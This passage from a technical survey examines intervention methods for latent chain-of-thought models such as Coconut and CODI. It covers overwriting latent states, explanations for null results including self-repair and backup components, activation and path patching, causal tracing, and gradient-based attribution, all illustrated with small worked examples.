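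Some evidence suggests that disturbances grow in Coconut. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the sequence of latent states as a path through space and measures how quickly small differences expand. It describes Coconut as "an unstable expanding system" and CODI as a stable attractor, meaning that its states tend to settle. This fits with Coconut having more arrows from early steps to the last. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a growing difference between latent states may not produce a growing difference between answer probabilities.

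Holding the intermediate state fixed would show whether the first state affects the third directly. In the doubling chain, if we set $h_1$ to zero but keep $h_2$ at its baseline value of 2, the third state is still 4, so the first has no direct effect on it. Changing the third rule to $h_3 = h_2 + 2h_1$ adds a direct effect, or skip. The baseline states are still 1, 2 and 4, and the graph still has the same two arrows, from the first state to the third and from the second to the third. But with $h_1$ at zero and $h_2$ held at 2, the third state now drops from 4 to 2 because of the skip.

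In a six-step model, ten of the 15 pairs of steps have at least one step between them. Testing whether the earlier step in each of these pairs affects the later one directly, skipping the steps in between, would take ten more intervened runs per question. Each run would have to hold fixed the vectors, keys and values at the intermediate positions. Avra98's interventions on star-graph models addressed a similar question: whether the answer depends on the last latent state or on earlier ones. If earlier states affect the answer only through the last one, an arrow drawn directly from the middle of the sequence to the answer is misleading.

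The readout can also create an apparent link between two steps. In normal decoding, the model writes its answer while attending to every latent position, including the overwritten one. If the early readout works the same way, overwriting step one can change the answer read at step six even if the sixth state stays the same. To measure only the effect on the sixth state, an experimenter could copy that state from the intervened run into the baseline run and score the answer there.

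Li and colleagues' matrices are good evidence that overwriting an early step can strongly affect answers read much later, but they don't show that the effect skips the steps in between.

### The comparison with written reasoning

For the models that reason in writing, Li and colleagues represent each step by the last-layer hidden state at its final token. Each step in the latent models is also a last-layer hidden state, but the two kinds of model use that vector differently.

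A latent model feeds its last-layer state back in as its next input. In a model that writes its reasoning, that state affects later steps only through the chosen token, because no further layer computes keys and values from it for later positions to attend to.

Overwriting that state with zeros could therefore directly change at most one token. If the experimenter kept the original text, nothing after that token would change. If the model regenerated the rest, it would continue from an arbitrary token, because a state of zeros gives every token the same score in a model without output biases. The experimenter could also insert the altered vector elsewhere, such as in the next input, but a model trained only on token embeddings would not have been trained on such an input.

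Li and colleagues don't specify where they inserted the altered state in written reasoning or whether the model rewrote the later text. Each possible setup would test something different, and none would closely match overwriting a step in a latent model.

After an overwrite, far more of a written step also remains than of a latent one. One of their training examples contains the step "600*30/100=180". Altering the hidden state at its last token leaves 180 in the text, where every later step can use it. In a latent model, the overwrite removes the main vector passed from one step to the next, although cached keys and values may keep some of that vector's content. Written reasoning might recover from an overwrite within a step or two because the text is still there, which would produce the short links in Li and colleagues' graphs.

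The averages for written steps may also come from different sets of problems, because many GSM8K solutions have fewer than six written steps and Li and colleagues leave out the missing ones. The link from step one to step two can then be averaged over nearly all the problems, while the link from step one to step six is averaged only over those with the longest solutions. This doesn't happen in the latent matrix, because every latent run has six steps.

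The contrast between written reasoning that runs as a chain and latent reasoning that skips steps is therefore weak evidence about how the two differ. A fairer test would replace a whole written step, let the model rewrite everything after it, and compare both kinds of model on the same problems.

### Two readouts disagree on StrategyQA

Li and colleagues' last experiment asked whether a model keeps both possible answers open as it reasons. They sampled several runs for each StrategyQA question and kept the questions on which the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. At each latent step, they estimated the probability of each answer and took the smaller one:

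$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_Y(t),\; p_N(t)\big)$$

They call this the superposition score. It is 0.5 when the answers are equally likely and close to zero when one dominates.

Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities in two ways. The teacher-forced readout gave low scores at every step, which suggests that the model settles on an answer almost from the start. A probe applied to the latent state gave substantially higher scores that dropped only at the last step, which suggests that the model keeps both answers open until the end. Li and colleagues propose that both are true, with the output favouring one answer while the latent states still contain information about the other.

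The probe's high scores could mean that a state represents both answers or, more simply, that it represents neither. The main text describes a fixed procedure that turns a state into next-token probabilities, but the appendix describes a separate classifier for each step, trained to predict the run's final answer. If a state has no information the classifier can use, the classifier's best prediction is about 50% for each answer, which gives the highest possible score.

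The sampling could make this worse. Li and colleagues list sampling settings such as temperature, which affect the choice of words but not the latent states. Without added noise, a Coconut or CODI model produces the same latent states every time it is given the same question. The classifier would then receive identical vectors, some labelled yes and others no, and couldn't predict the outcome of an individual run however clearly the model represented its answer.

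The low teacher-forced scores also need careful interpretation, because the experiment kept only questions on which the model had given both answers. A model can give both even when one is unlikely. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. In that case, the low scores mean that the model strongly favors one answer but has not ruled out the other.

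The disagreement shows that a claim about when a model commits to an answer has to name the readout. Checking the probe's accuracy at each step on questions left out of its training would help show what its scores mean. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the high scores reflect the probe's inability to tell the answers apart. If the probe predicted well and still gave both answers substantial probability on questions where the model's answer wavers, the case for superposition would be stronger. StrategyQA's test set has only 229 questions before any filtering, so this check would probably need a larger set.

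## When the answer does not change

When an overwrite leaves the answer unchanged, there are at least four possible explanations. It may be that nothing later depends on the step's state. The model may bypass the step and reach the answer through the question or the cache. Another latent state may hold a copy of the same information. Or the later steps may correct the damage as the model recomputes them.

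### Four systems with the same null result

Suppose the question is the number $x = 3$, and a model computes two latent states and an answer. The table gives a set of rules for each explanation.

| Explanation | First state | Second state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | $h_1 = x$ | $h_2 = x$ | $y = h_2$ |
| Bypass | $h_1 = x$ | $h_2 = h_1$ | $y = \max(h_2, x)$ |
| Backup | $h_1 = x$ | $h_2 = x$ | $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ |
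| Correction | $h_1 = x$ | $h_2 = x - h_1$ | $y = h_1 + h_2$ |

All four systems answer 3 in the baseline run. If we set $h_1$ to 0 and recompute, all four still answer 3.

In the backup system, both states equal 3 and neither depends on the other. Setting $h_1$ to 0 gives $\max(0, 3) = 3$, and setting $h_2$ to 0 gives $\max(3, 0) = 3$. Setting both to 0 gives 0. An experimenter who overwrote one state at a time would see no change either time and might conclude that the model needs neither state, when it needs at least one.

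In the correction system, the second state is 0 in the baseline run. It rises to 3 only when the first state falls to 0, so the information that keeps the answer unchanged isn't present until the overwrite.

The labels overlap when a model always takes its answer straight from the question, because the latent step is then unused and the question is the bypass. Only the bypass label is correct when the model normally relies on the latent step but uses the question instead after the overwrite.

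### Removing every latent state

Aswal and colleagues' removal experiment on GPT-2 models, whose arithmetic results came up earlier, narrows the possible explanations for an unchanged answer. They skipped the latent phase at test time, so the model went straight from the question to the answer and couldn't rely on a backup in another latent state. Skipping the phase removes more than overwriting all six vectors would, because it also removes the keys and values cached at the latent positions.

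| Model | Graph problems, with latent steps | Without | Arithmetic, with latent steps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens instead of latent states | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The graph problems are ProsQA's 500 test questions, so Coconut's accuracy fell by the equivalent of one question. The model had no latent phase, so neither a backup copy nor a correction inside that phase can explain this. It must have computed each answer from the question alone.

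The experiment shows that Coconut can solve this task without its latent steps, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores them when it has them. Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may solve the task through a different circuit once the latent steps are gone.

Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic, though some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. Without latent steps the model scored 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 reached when trained to answer directly. Even the pause-token model, which never feeds a hidden state back in, lost five points.

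The variant with a perturbed curriculum, whose training drew on other stages of the schedule 30% of the time, did better on arithmetic but worse on graph problems without its latent states. Because of results like these, Aswal and colleagues describe the use of latent states as a matter of degree. They think the useful question is how strongly a state influences the answer for a given model, task and training method. They also found that amplifying certain directions in Coconut's states could flip graph answers, although deleting those directions did not reduce accuracy.

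The differences between tasks and variants support this view better than the amplification does. Multiplying part of a state by up to 100 shows that the state can affect the answer, but gives little evidence about whether it does so in normal use. The comparison between tasks also has a weakness, because each task had separately trained models.

### A null result can develop during training

Jin and colleagues tested GPT-2 Coconut models at many points in training instead of only at the end. Besides overwriting latent states, they edited the questions. In 405 of ProsQA's 500 test questions, they could change a single statement so that the other candidate became the correct answer, and they checked each edit with a search program. Their measure of responsiveness counts how often the model follows such an edit, among questions it originally got right:

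$$P(\text{new correct answer after the edit} \mid \text{correct answer before it})$$

| Epoch | Latent states | Accuracy on original questions | Responsiveness to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 72.8% | 69.5% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 37.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28.3% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 16.6% |

Between epochs 11 and 20, the model became much better at answering the original questions but much worse at adjusting its answers when the questions changed. At epoch 48, it gave the original answer to both versions of 326 questions. Accuracy rose steadily, so it did not reveal this problem.

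Most of the fall in responsiveness came between epochs 15 and 16, when training replaced a third written step with a latent state. Responsiveness fell at the same point in two more runs with different seeds. In another run, Jin and colleagues delayed the change by six epochs, and responsiveness held between 64% and 69% until the third latent state was introduced. It then dropped from 65% to 44% in one epoch. This is good evidence that the switch to a latent step, and not just the extra training, caused the drop.

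At epoch 48, on a matched set of 345 questions, the model answered 96.8% correctly when an edit preserved the answer but only 20.9% when an edit changed it. Editing a question therefore did not by itself make the model fail. The model would produce this pattern if it ignored the edits, but it could also do so if it failed to generalize to the altered graphs.

The overwrites followed a similar course. Replacing all the latent states with noise of matched length changed 13.9% of ProsQA answers at epoch 6 and none at epoch 48, even though the model had one latent state at epoch 6 and six at epoch 48. An experimenter with only the final model would have found no effect and missed that the answers had earlier depended on the latent states.

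The latent states retained a little influence even when the answer did not change. Among the 68 questions where the model stopped following the edit at epoch 16, noise lowered the answer's log-probability margin on the edited version by a median of 1.71 at epoch 15, 0.58 at epoch 16 and 0.20 at epoch 48.

All this is consistent with the model getting what it needs directly from the question, bypassing the latent states. In a further test, Jin and colleagues swapped latent states between the original and edited versions of each question, and only two of 2,430 answers changed. The model could still read the question in each run, so it could recover the information there. But the test supports a bypass less strongly than that count suggests, because by epoch 48 the model gave the same answer to both versions of most questions, and for those a swap had no different answer to transfer.

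### The same problems in two answer formats

The decline in influence doesn't occur in every case. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model to write the numerical answers to GSM8K problems and another to choose between the correct number and a distractor. They then replaced all the latent states at successive points in training.

| Replacement | Format | Answers changed, first checkpoint | Answers changed, last checkpoint |
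|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of matched length | Open-ended | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| Noise of matched length | Two choices | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| States from another question | Open-ended | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| States from another question | Two choices | 33.3% | 11.3% |

On the same problems, the open-ended model became more dependent on its latent states, while the two-choice model became less dependent. A limit on how many two-choice answers can change doesn't explain these opposite trends. Having two visible options may let the model find the right one by a shortcut, such as a rough estimate of the answer's size.

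The comparison is limited because it used one training run per format, and each run started from a different model that had learned to write out its reasoning. Still, it strengthens the suspicion that answer format accounts for much of the gap Li and colleagues found between GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

A null result therefore applies only to the checkpoint, task and answer format tested. For Coconut, the most useful checkpoints to test are those just before and after each increase in the number of latent states. An experimenter who has only the final model can at least test the same problems in a second answer format, though a model trained on one format may do badly on another for unrelated reasons.

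### Self-repair between layers

The fourth explanation, correction by later steps, has been studied for longer in ordinary language models, where later layers correct for changes to earlier ones. Researchers had already found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the original answer.

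When McGrath and colleagues replaced attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout had not taught it to compensate. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

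Later work measured how widespread this is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes while they processed general text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

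Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that removing a head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of it came from normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of its length before the model computes the scores. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so normalization then scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by 2%. The score changes by about

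$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$$

instead of $-0.5$. No other part of the model has taken over the head's job. In a latent model, something similar could happen at any later position that adds information from earlier positions to its own vector and then normalizes the result.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The model must complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three main heads help it choose "Mary". Removing them lowered Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined direct contribution of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

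Gong and colleagues then removed the three main heads but held the eight others at their baseline outputs. This eliminated a further 0.57 of the lead, which shows that the eight heads' response had been preserving the answer. They call these heads backups, but because the heads change their output after the damage, they behave like the correction system in the small example rather than the backup system, where the second state is 3 all along.

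They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. Testing more questions wouldn't distinguish the two, so the experimenter has to remove the main component first.

### Does the compensation switch on, or was it always there?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this compensation needs no dormant backup. In their account, some later components counteract an earlier one all the time. When an experimenter removes the earlier component, this opposition weakens or reverses, which looks like a backup taking over.

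They tested the idea on true-or-false statements in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of removing them, they moved their activations in stages from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the original value and $-1$ at the opposite one, a later component's contribution followed

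$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants for that component and type of statement. A component with negative $\gamma$ opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

In the small example, the rule $h_2 = x - h_1$ responds in proportion, so halving $h_1$ to 1.5 raises $h_2$ to 1.5 and the answer stays at 3. If the second state instead switches from 0 to 3 whenever $h_1$ differs from $x$, setting $h_1$ to 0 still gives 3, but halving it gives $1.5 + 3 = 4.5$. An experimenter could run the same check on a latent model by moving a state part of the way towards a donor state, though a point between two normal states can be off-distribution.

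The straight-line result is strong for the components Ahmad and colleagues chose, but they chose them for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the result doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. In the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

Some correction also happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's hidden states on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not GPT-2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine of about $-0.2$. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. This is speculation, but if the same mechanism dampens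 an altered latent state, null results could be more common in latent models built on Llama and Qwen than in those built on GPT-2.

These experiments all concern layers in ordinary language models, so they don't establish that latent reasoning models correct for an overwritten step. That correction would have to work through the recomputed states at later positions.

### Recovery in a recursive model

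A closer parallel comes from the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of a few million parameters that solves puzzles by updating two states over and over. One is an answer state $y$, which the model decodes into the finished grid. The other is a reasoning state $z$, which it never decodes. With $x$ as the puzzle, the updates are

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z)$$

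The model repeats this cycle three times in each supervision step, so it updates the reasoning state 18 times and the answer state three times.

In *Resample the Answer*, Illouz (2026) tested what happens when one of these states is suddenly wrong. He ran two copies of the model's attempt at each of 140 Sudoku puzzles it had failed to solve. In one copy, he replaced the reasoning state in every grid cell with a random vector. The cosine similarity between the two copies' reasoning states fell to 0, then rose to 0.829 one supervision step later.

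The model apparently recomputed much of the reasoning state from the puzzle and the answer state, which were both intact. Replacing the answer state in the fillable cells instead disturbed the reasoning state more, with a cosine of 0.565 between the reasoning states after one step.

The recovery was only partial. A cosine of 0.829 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, and some of the similarity may come from features that the reasoning states of all puzzles share. The cosine then drifted down to 0.736 by the sixteenth step, where the two copies filled in about 22% of the fillable cells differently.

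A coarser measure, the number of failures the model eventually solved, would have hidden this. Illouz let the model continue for up to 16 more rounds of 16 supervision steps each. It solved 104 of its original failures without interference and an average of 104.7 when he replaced the reasoning state in the fillable cells at the start of each round. Replacing the answer state raised the count to 125.

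Coconut and CODI models could recover similarly, but they have at most five latent steps after an overwrite, while this model updates its reasoning state 18 times in a single supervision step. The result applies more directly to looped models that receive the encoded question again on every round, such as the one by Geiping and colleagues.

### Which follow-up separates which explanation

The four small systems all gave 3 when we set $h_1$ to 0. Adding a second intervention separates them.

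| Explanation | $h_2$ set to 0 alone | Both set to 0 | $h_1$ set to 0, $h_2$ held at its baseline value | $h_1$ set to 0, question hidden from the answer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bypass | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Correction | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

**Joint overwrites** look for a backup. The experimenter also has to overwrite each state alone, because the unused system also gives 0 when both states are 0. The useful quantity is how much the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones:

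$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop in the answer. The expression equals $3 - 0 - 0 = 3$ for the backup system and $3 - 0 - 3 = 0$ for the unused system. It also equals 3 for the correction system, so a joint overwrite can't distinguish a backup from a correction.

In a six-state model, it makes sense to overwrite all six states first. If the answers still don't change, no other latent vector contains a backup. On ProsQA, the answers from Jin and colleagues' Llama-based CODI model changed little when averages replaced all six states. If many answers do change, the next step is to overwrite two states at a time. There are 15 such pairs, but testing them will miss a backup that exists in three places. Replacement states should come from the same donor run so that they are at least consistent with one another.

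**Freezing later states** tests whether later steps corrected for the overwrite. The experimenter overwrites state $t$ and holds the later vectors, keys and values at baseline. If the answer now changes, the later steps had been compensating. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the frozen states may still carry information from the original state $t$, as the last state did in Avra98's star-graph models.

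Later steps may have repaired the damage from the overwrite, so the experimenter should also compare the recomputed states with their baseline values at each step, as Illouz did. A gap that shrinks over the steps suggests recovery. So does finding that overwriting an early state has less effect than overwriting a late one, since fewer steps remain after a late overwrite to repair the damage, though the later states might just matter more. If overwriting the last latent state doesn't change the answer, correction by later latent steps can't be the reason, because there are none.

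**Cutting the cache** tests whether information reaches later positions by a route that bypasses the overwrite. The experimenter blocks those positions from attending to the question, or to the keys and values cached at the overwritten step, and repeats the overwrite. This takes four runs: neither change, the overwrite alone, the block alone, and both. The block alone should leave most answers intact. If it ruins them, as hiding the question from a small model easily could, the test can't show what the overwrite adds.

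Blocking a single route may also be too narrow a test. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing whole attention heads from a 410-million-parameter model made backup heads respond, but cutting only those heads' direct input to later heads did not. In a latent model, the question can reach the answer directly or through any later latent position, so the experimenter should block these routes separately and then together.

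No single follow-up can establish that the model doesn't use a step. The results support that explanation only if the answer's probability, not just the answer, stays the same in all three follow-ups, and the replacement values are ones the model can't easily ignore.

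## Comparison with activation patching, probes and gradient methods

Overwriting a latent state is one of several ways to find out which parts of a network a task depends on. It is most similar to activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another. Probes and gradients take less compute because they don't need a new run for every change, but they measure different things. On Coconut and CODI, the results of these methods sometimes seem to contradict each other.

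### Activation patching, step by step

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, by Jia Liang and Liangming Pan, applies activation patching to CODI on a task simple enough to check by hand. Each question is a short list of numbers. The first number starts a running result, and each later number updates it:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. For the question 3, 4, 5, the intermediate result is $3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$. The last update gives $13 \times 5 + 1 = 66$, so the answer is the remainder, 16. The default model is a transformer with three layers and six latent steps.

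A patching experiment on this question takes four operations:

1. Run the model on 3, 4, 5 and store its activations. This is the clean run, and the model answers 16.
2. Change one number and run the model again. Liang and Pan double it, so the question becomes 3, 8, 5, with an intermediate result of 25 and an answer of 26. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one from the clean run.
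4. Let the model compute everything that follows, and check whether the answer returns to 16.

The recovery score compares the three runs over many questions:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of runs that give the clean answer. If this share is 100% in the clean runs, 2% in the corrupted runs and 80% after the patch, recovery is $78/98$, or about 0.8.

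When Liang and Pan changed the second number, patching at the opening marker after the second layer restored every answer. Patching at the first latent position restored around 80% of answers, and patching in the earlier layers of the second restored around 70%, while patching at later positions restored none. When they changed the third and last number, patching at any latent position restored no answers, but patching at the position that produces the answer, again after the second layer, restored all of them. The latent states therefore seem to carry the intermediate result, while the last number seems to reach the answer by a separate route.

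An experimenter can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose two latent states are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the experimenter patches only the first.

| Rule for the answer | Clean state copied into corrupted run | Corrupted state copied into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ | 1, recovered | 1, unchanged |
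| $y = \min(h_1, h_2)$ | 0, not recovered | 0, disrupted |

Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the model can still reach the answer without the original state. Overwriting a baseline run with a donor state is the second kind of test, so it can miss a state's contribution when the model has another way to reach the answer. Restoring the same state in a corrupted run would reveal that contribution.

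### Patching also recomputes what follows

After a patch, the model recomputes everything that depends on the new activation, just as it does after an overwrite. If the experimenter replaces the activation at the opening marker after the second layer, the third layer computes its output from the new activation, and later positions can use the result.

A patch uses an activation from another run, so an overwrite is also a patch when it uses a donor state. An overwrite can instead use zeros, an average or noise.

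Activation patching also tends to work on smaller units than overwriting a latent state. A model with 12 layers and six latent positions has only six latent states to overwrite but 78 places to patch, counting the input and the 12 layer outputs at each position. Patching the input to a latent position, before the first layer, is the same as overwriting its latent state. A patch after layer $k$ changes that position's keys and values only in the layers above $k$. After the last layer, there are no keys or values left to change at that position, so the patch affects only the vector that becomes the next latent state.

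The last difference is whether later latent states change. In an ordinary prompt, the input to each later position is a fixed word, so patching doesn't change it. In a latent model, the experimenter can either recompute the later states or freeze them. Researchers call both versions patching, so a description of the experiment has to specify the version.

### Isolating a route with path patching

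A standard patch measures the effect of an activation by every route. Path patching follows the change along a chosen link, from a sending activation to a receiving one:

1. Run the baseline and store every activation.
2. Overwrite the sender, hold everything between it and the receiver at baseline, and record the receiver's new value.
3. Start again from the baseline, write only that recorded value into the receiver, and recompute what follows.

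The sender has its normal value in the third run, so it can't influence the answer by another route.

The three-state chain from earlier had $h_2 = 2h_1$ and $h_3 = h_2 + h_1$, with baseline values of 3, 6 and 9. To test the link from the first state to the second, we set $h_1$ to 0, and $h_2$ becomes 0. Then we restore $h_1$ to 3 and write 0 into $h_2$. The third state becomes $0 + 3 = 3$, so the route through $h_2$ accounts for a change of $-6$. The direct link from the first state to the third accounts for $-3$.

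Path patching also finds both routes when the third rule multiplies the two states, the case where subtracting the direct effect from the total effect failed.

The number of routes between two latent states doubles with each state in between, because a route can include or skip it. There are therefore 16 routes between the first and sixth states. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating computation in language models. It reports that existing path-patching techniques change a set of routes with shared links, whereas one method it describes, Isolating Path Effects, follows a single route from the input to the output.

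An attention knockout is a simpler way to cut a route. It blocks one position from attending to another, as in the cache test described earlier.

### Swapping in another problem's activations

Liang and Pan used a swap and a knockout to trace the intermediate result. The swap, described earlier, was between questions with the same last number but different intermediate results. For the knockout, they blocked the answer position from attending to the opening marker, the closing marker and all but one of the latent positions, but let it attend to the question.

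| Position | Swap: answer changed | Swap: donor's answer | Knockout: accuracy with only this position readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| First latent position | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Third | About half | – | 94% |
| Fourth | – | – | 80% |
| Fifth | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Sixth | – | 0% | 28% |

The swap had the strongest effect at the opening marker, even though the answer position could get almost no information directly from the marker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later latent positions, which recompute their activations from the altered marker.

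At the fifth latent position, the pattern was reversed. The swap rarely produced the donor's answer, but the model reached 47% accuracy with this position alone, far above the 2% expected from guessing among 50 answers. The most likely explanation is that several earlier positions hold the same intermediate result, so the answer position can still read the original after the fifth has changed. Liang and Pan conclude that the late positions are no longer the main route for the intermediate result. The knockout supports that conclusion for the intact model, but also suggests that the fifth position often holds a usable copy. Swapping the third to sixth positions together would test this.

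The paired questions share their last number, so a state carrying the donor's intermediate result would produce the same output as one carrying the donor's finished answer. The swap alone therefore can't distinguish the two, and the earlier patches with a changed last number help. If the first latent position had carried the finished answer, copying it from the clean run should have restored that answer, but it never did. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that this position passes on the intermediate result.

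The result doesn't extend to longer lists. With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably decodable from the latent states. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, since multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible values, and the model can often do without most of the earlier results. When they replaced 50 with the prime number 41, no multiplication lost information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the last intermediate result was no longer decodable.

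### Why a predicted answer is better evidence than a changed one

A changed answer may mean only that the swap disrupted the model. If disruption produced a random wrong answer, about one in 49 changed answers would match the donor's. At the first latent position, about 82% of the changed answers matched the donor's. Disruption alone would be very unlikely to produce so many matches, but transferring an intermediate result would produce them.

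A match between the changed answer and the donor's answer is more informative when there are more possible answers. ProsQA has only two, so if the donor's answer is the other option, every changed answer matches it, and the matches give no information beyond the flip rate. Even with many options, an artificial replacement value could produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model never normally uses.

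Cywinski and colleagues took their Llama-based CODI model and replaced the fifth latent vector, which seemed to hold the second intermediate result, with an average from problems where that result was different. The model then gave the answer that followed from the new value much more often than when they used a random vector as the replacement. This also worked when the average came from problems with different wording, which makes it less likely that the vector carried something specific to one template. The expected answer still didn't appear very often, perhaps because the original numbers remained in the question.

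To test whether the latent vectors were sufficient, they then replaced the question's activations with averages over 50 versions of the question containing different numbers. This preserved the problem's structure but removed most of the information about its numbers. The model almost never answered correctly until the original latent vectors were restored, which brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact questions. Vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate results restored accuracy equally well, but vectors with different intermediate results did not restore any. The intermediate results account for most of what the latent vectors contribute here, but the model also needs information from the question.

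The whole-sequence transplants by Chang and colleagues produced much less transfer, changing only 2.5% of answers. Their claim of "plan transfer" rests on a directional score, which they don't define, of 48.3% for latent transplants and 30.0% for transplanted written reasoning. If the score is the share of changed answers that switched to the donor's answer, the latent transplants succeeded on about 1.2% of questions and the written ones on 28.5%. If it is the share of transplants that made the donor's answer more probable, 48.3% is close to what random changes would give. Neither definition supports the claim that latent states transferred a plan better than text did.

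### Causal tracing on Coconut and CODI

Causal tracing is another name for copying clean activations into a corrupted run. Aswal and colleagues used it to compare the question with the latent states as sources of the answer. Their corrupted run used a different question with a different answer. They measured how much a patch reduced the divergence from the clean run:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

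A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean predictions, and a negative value means it moved the predictions further from the clean ones. The table shows the results of applying this formula to the average divergences for models built on GPT-2.

| Model and task | All question positions restored | All latent positions restored |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 90% | 7% |
| Coconut, GSM8K | 52% | 69% |
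| CODI, GSM8K | 60% | 48% |
| Pause tokens, GSM8K | 54% | 43% |

Almost all of the effect on ProsQA came from the question, but on GSM8K the latent positions had a large effect even with the wrong question still in place. Restoring any one of the first three latent positions in the Coconut model recovered 38–40%, compared with 21% for the fifth and 7% for the sixth. These percentages can't be treated as separate contributions and added together, because restoring one position may also repair later ones, and several positions may carry the same information.

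The figures for the question positions are surprisingly low on GSM8K. If the experimenter restores the whole question in an early layer and the model then regenerates its latent states, almost nothing should remain corrupted. Recovery of only about half suggests that the latent states kept much of the other question's content. The two questions may also have differed in length, so that their positions didn't line up.

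The pause-token model has no recurrence, yet restoring its pause positions recovered 43%. A patch can therefore show that a position holds useful information, but not that the model computed that information by recurrence.

### Gradients as a cheap estimate of a patch

A gradient measures how quickly the answer's score would change if an activation moved slightly in each direction. Attribution patching uses it to estimate the result of a patch without running one:

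$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement and $m$ is the answer's score. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every layer and position at once.

The gradient estimate works well only if the score changes roughly linearly between the two activations. Suppose the score is $m = \max(0, h - 2)$ and the patch changes $h$ from 1 to 5. The score rises from 0 to 3, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along the path between the activations. Here the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, which gives the correct estimate of $0.75 \times 4 = 3$.

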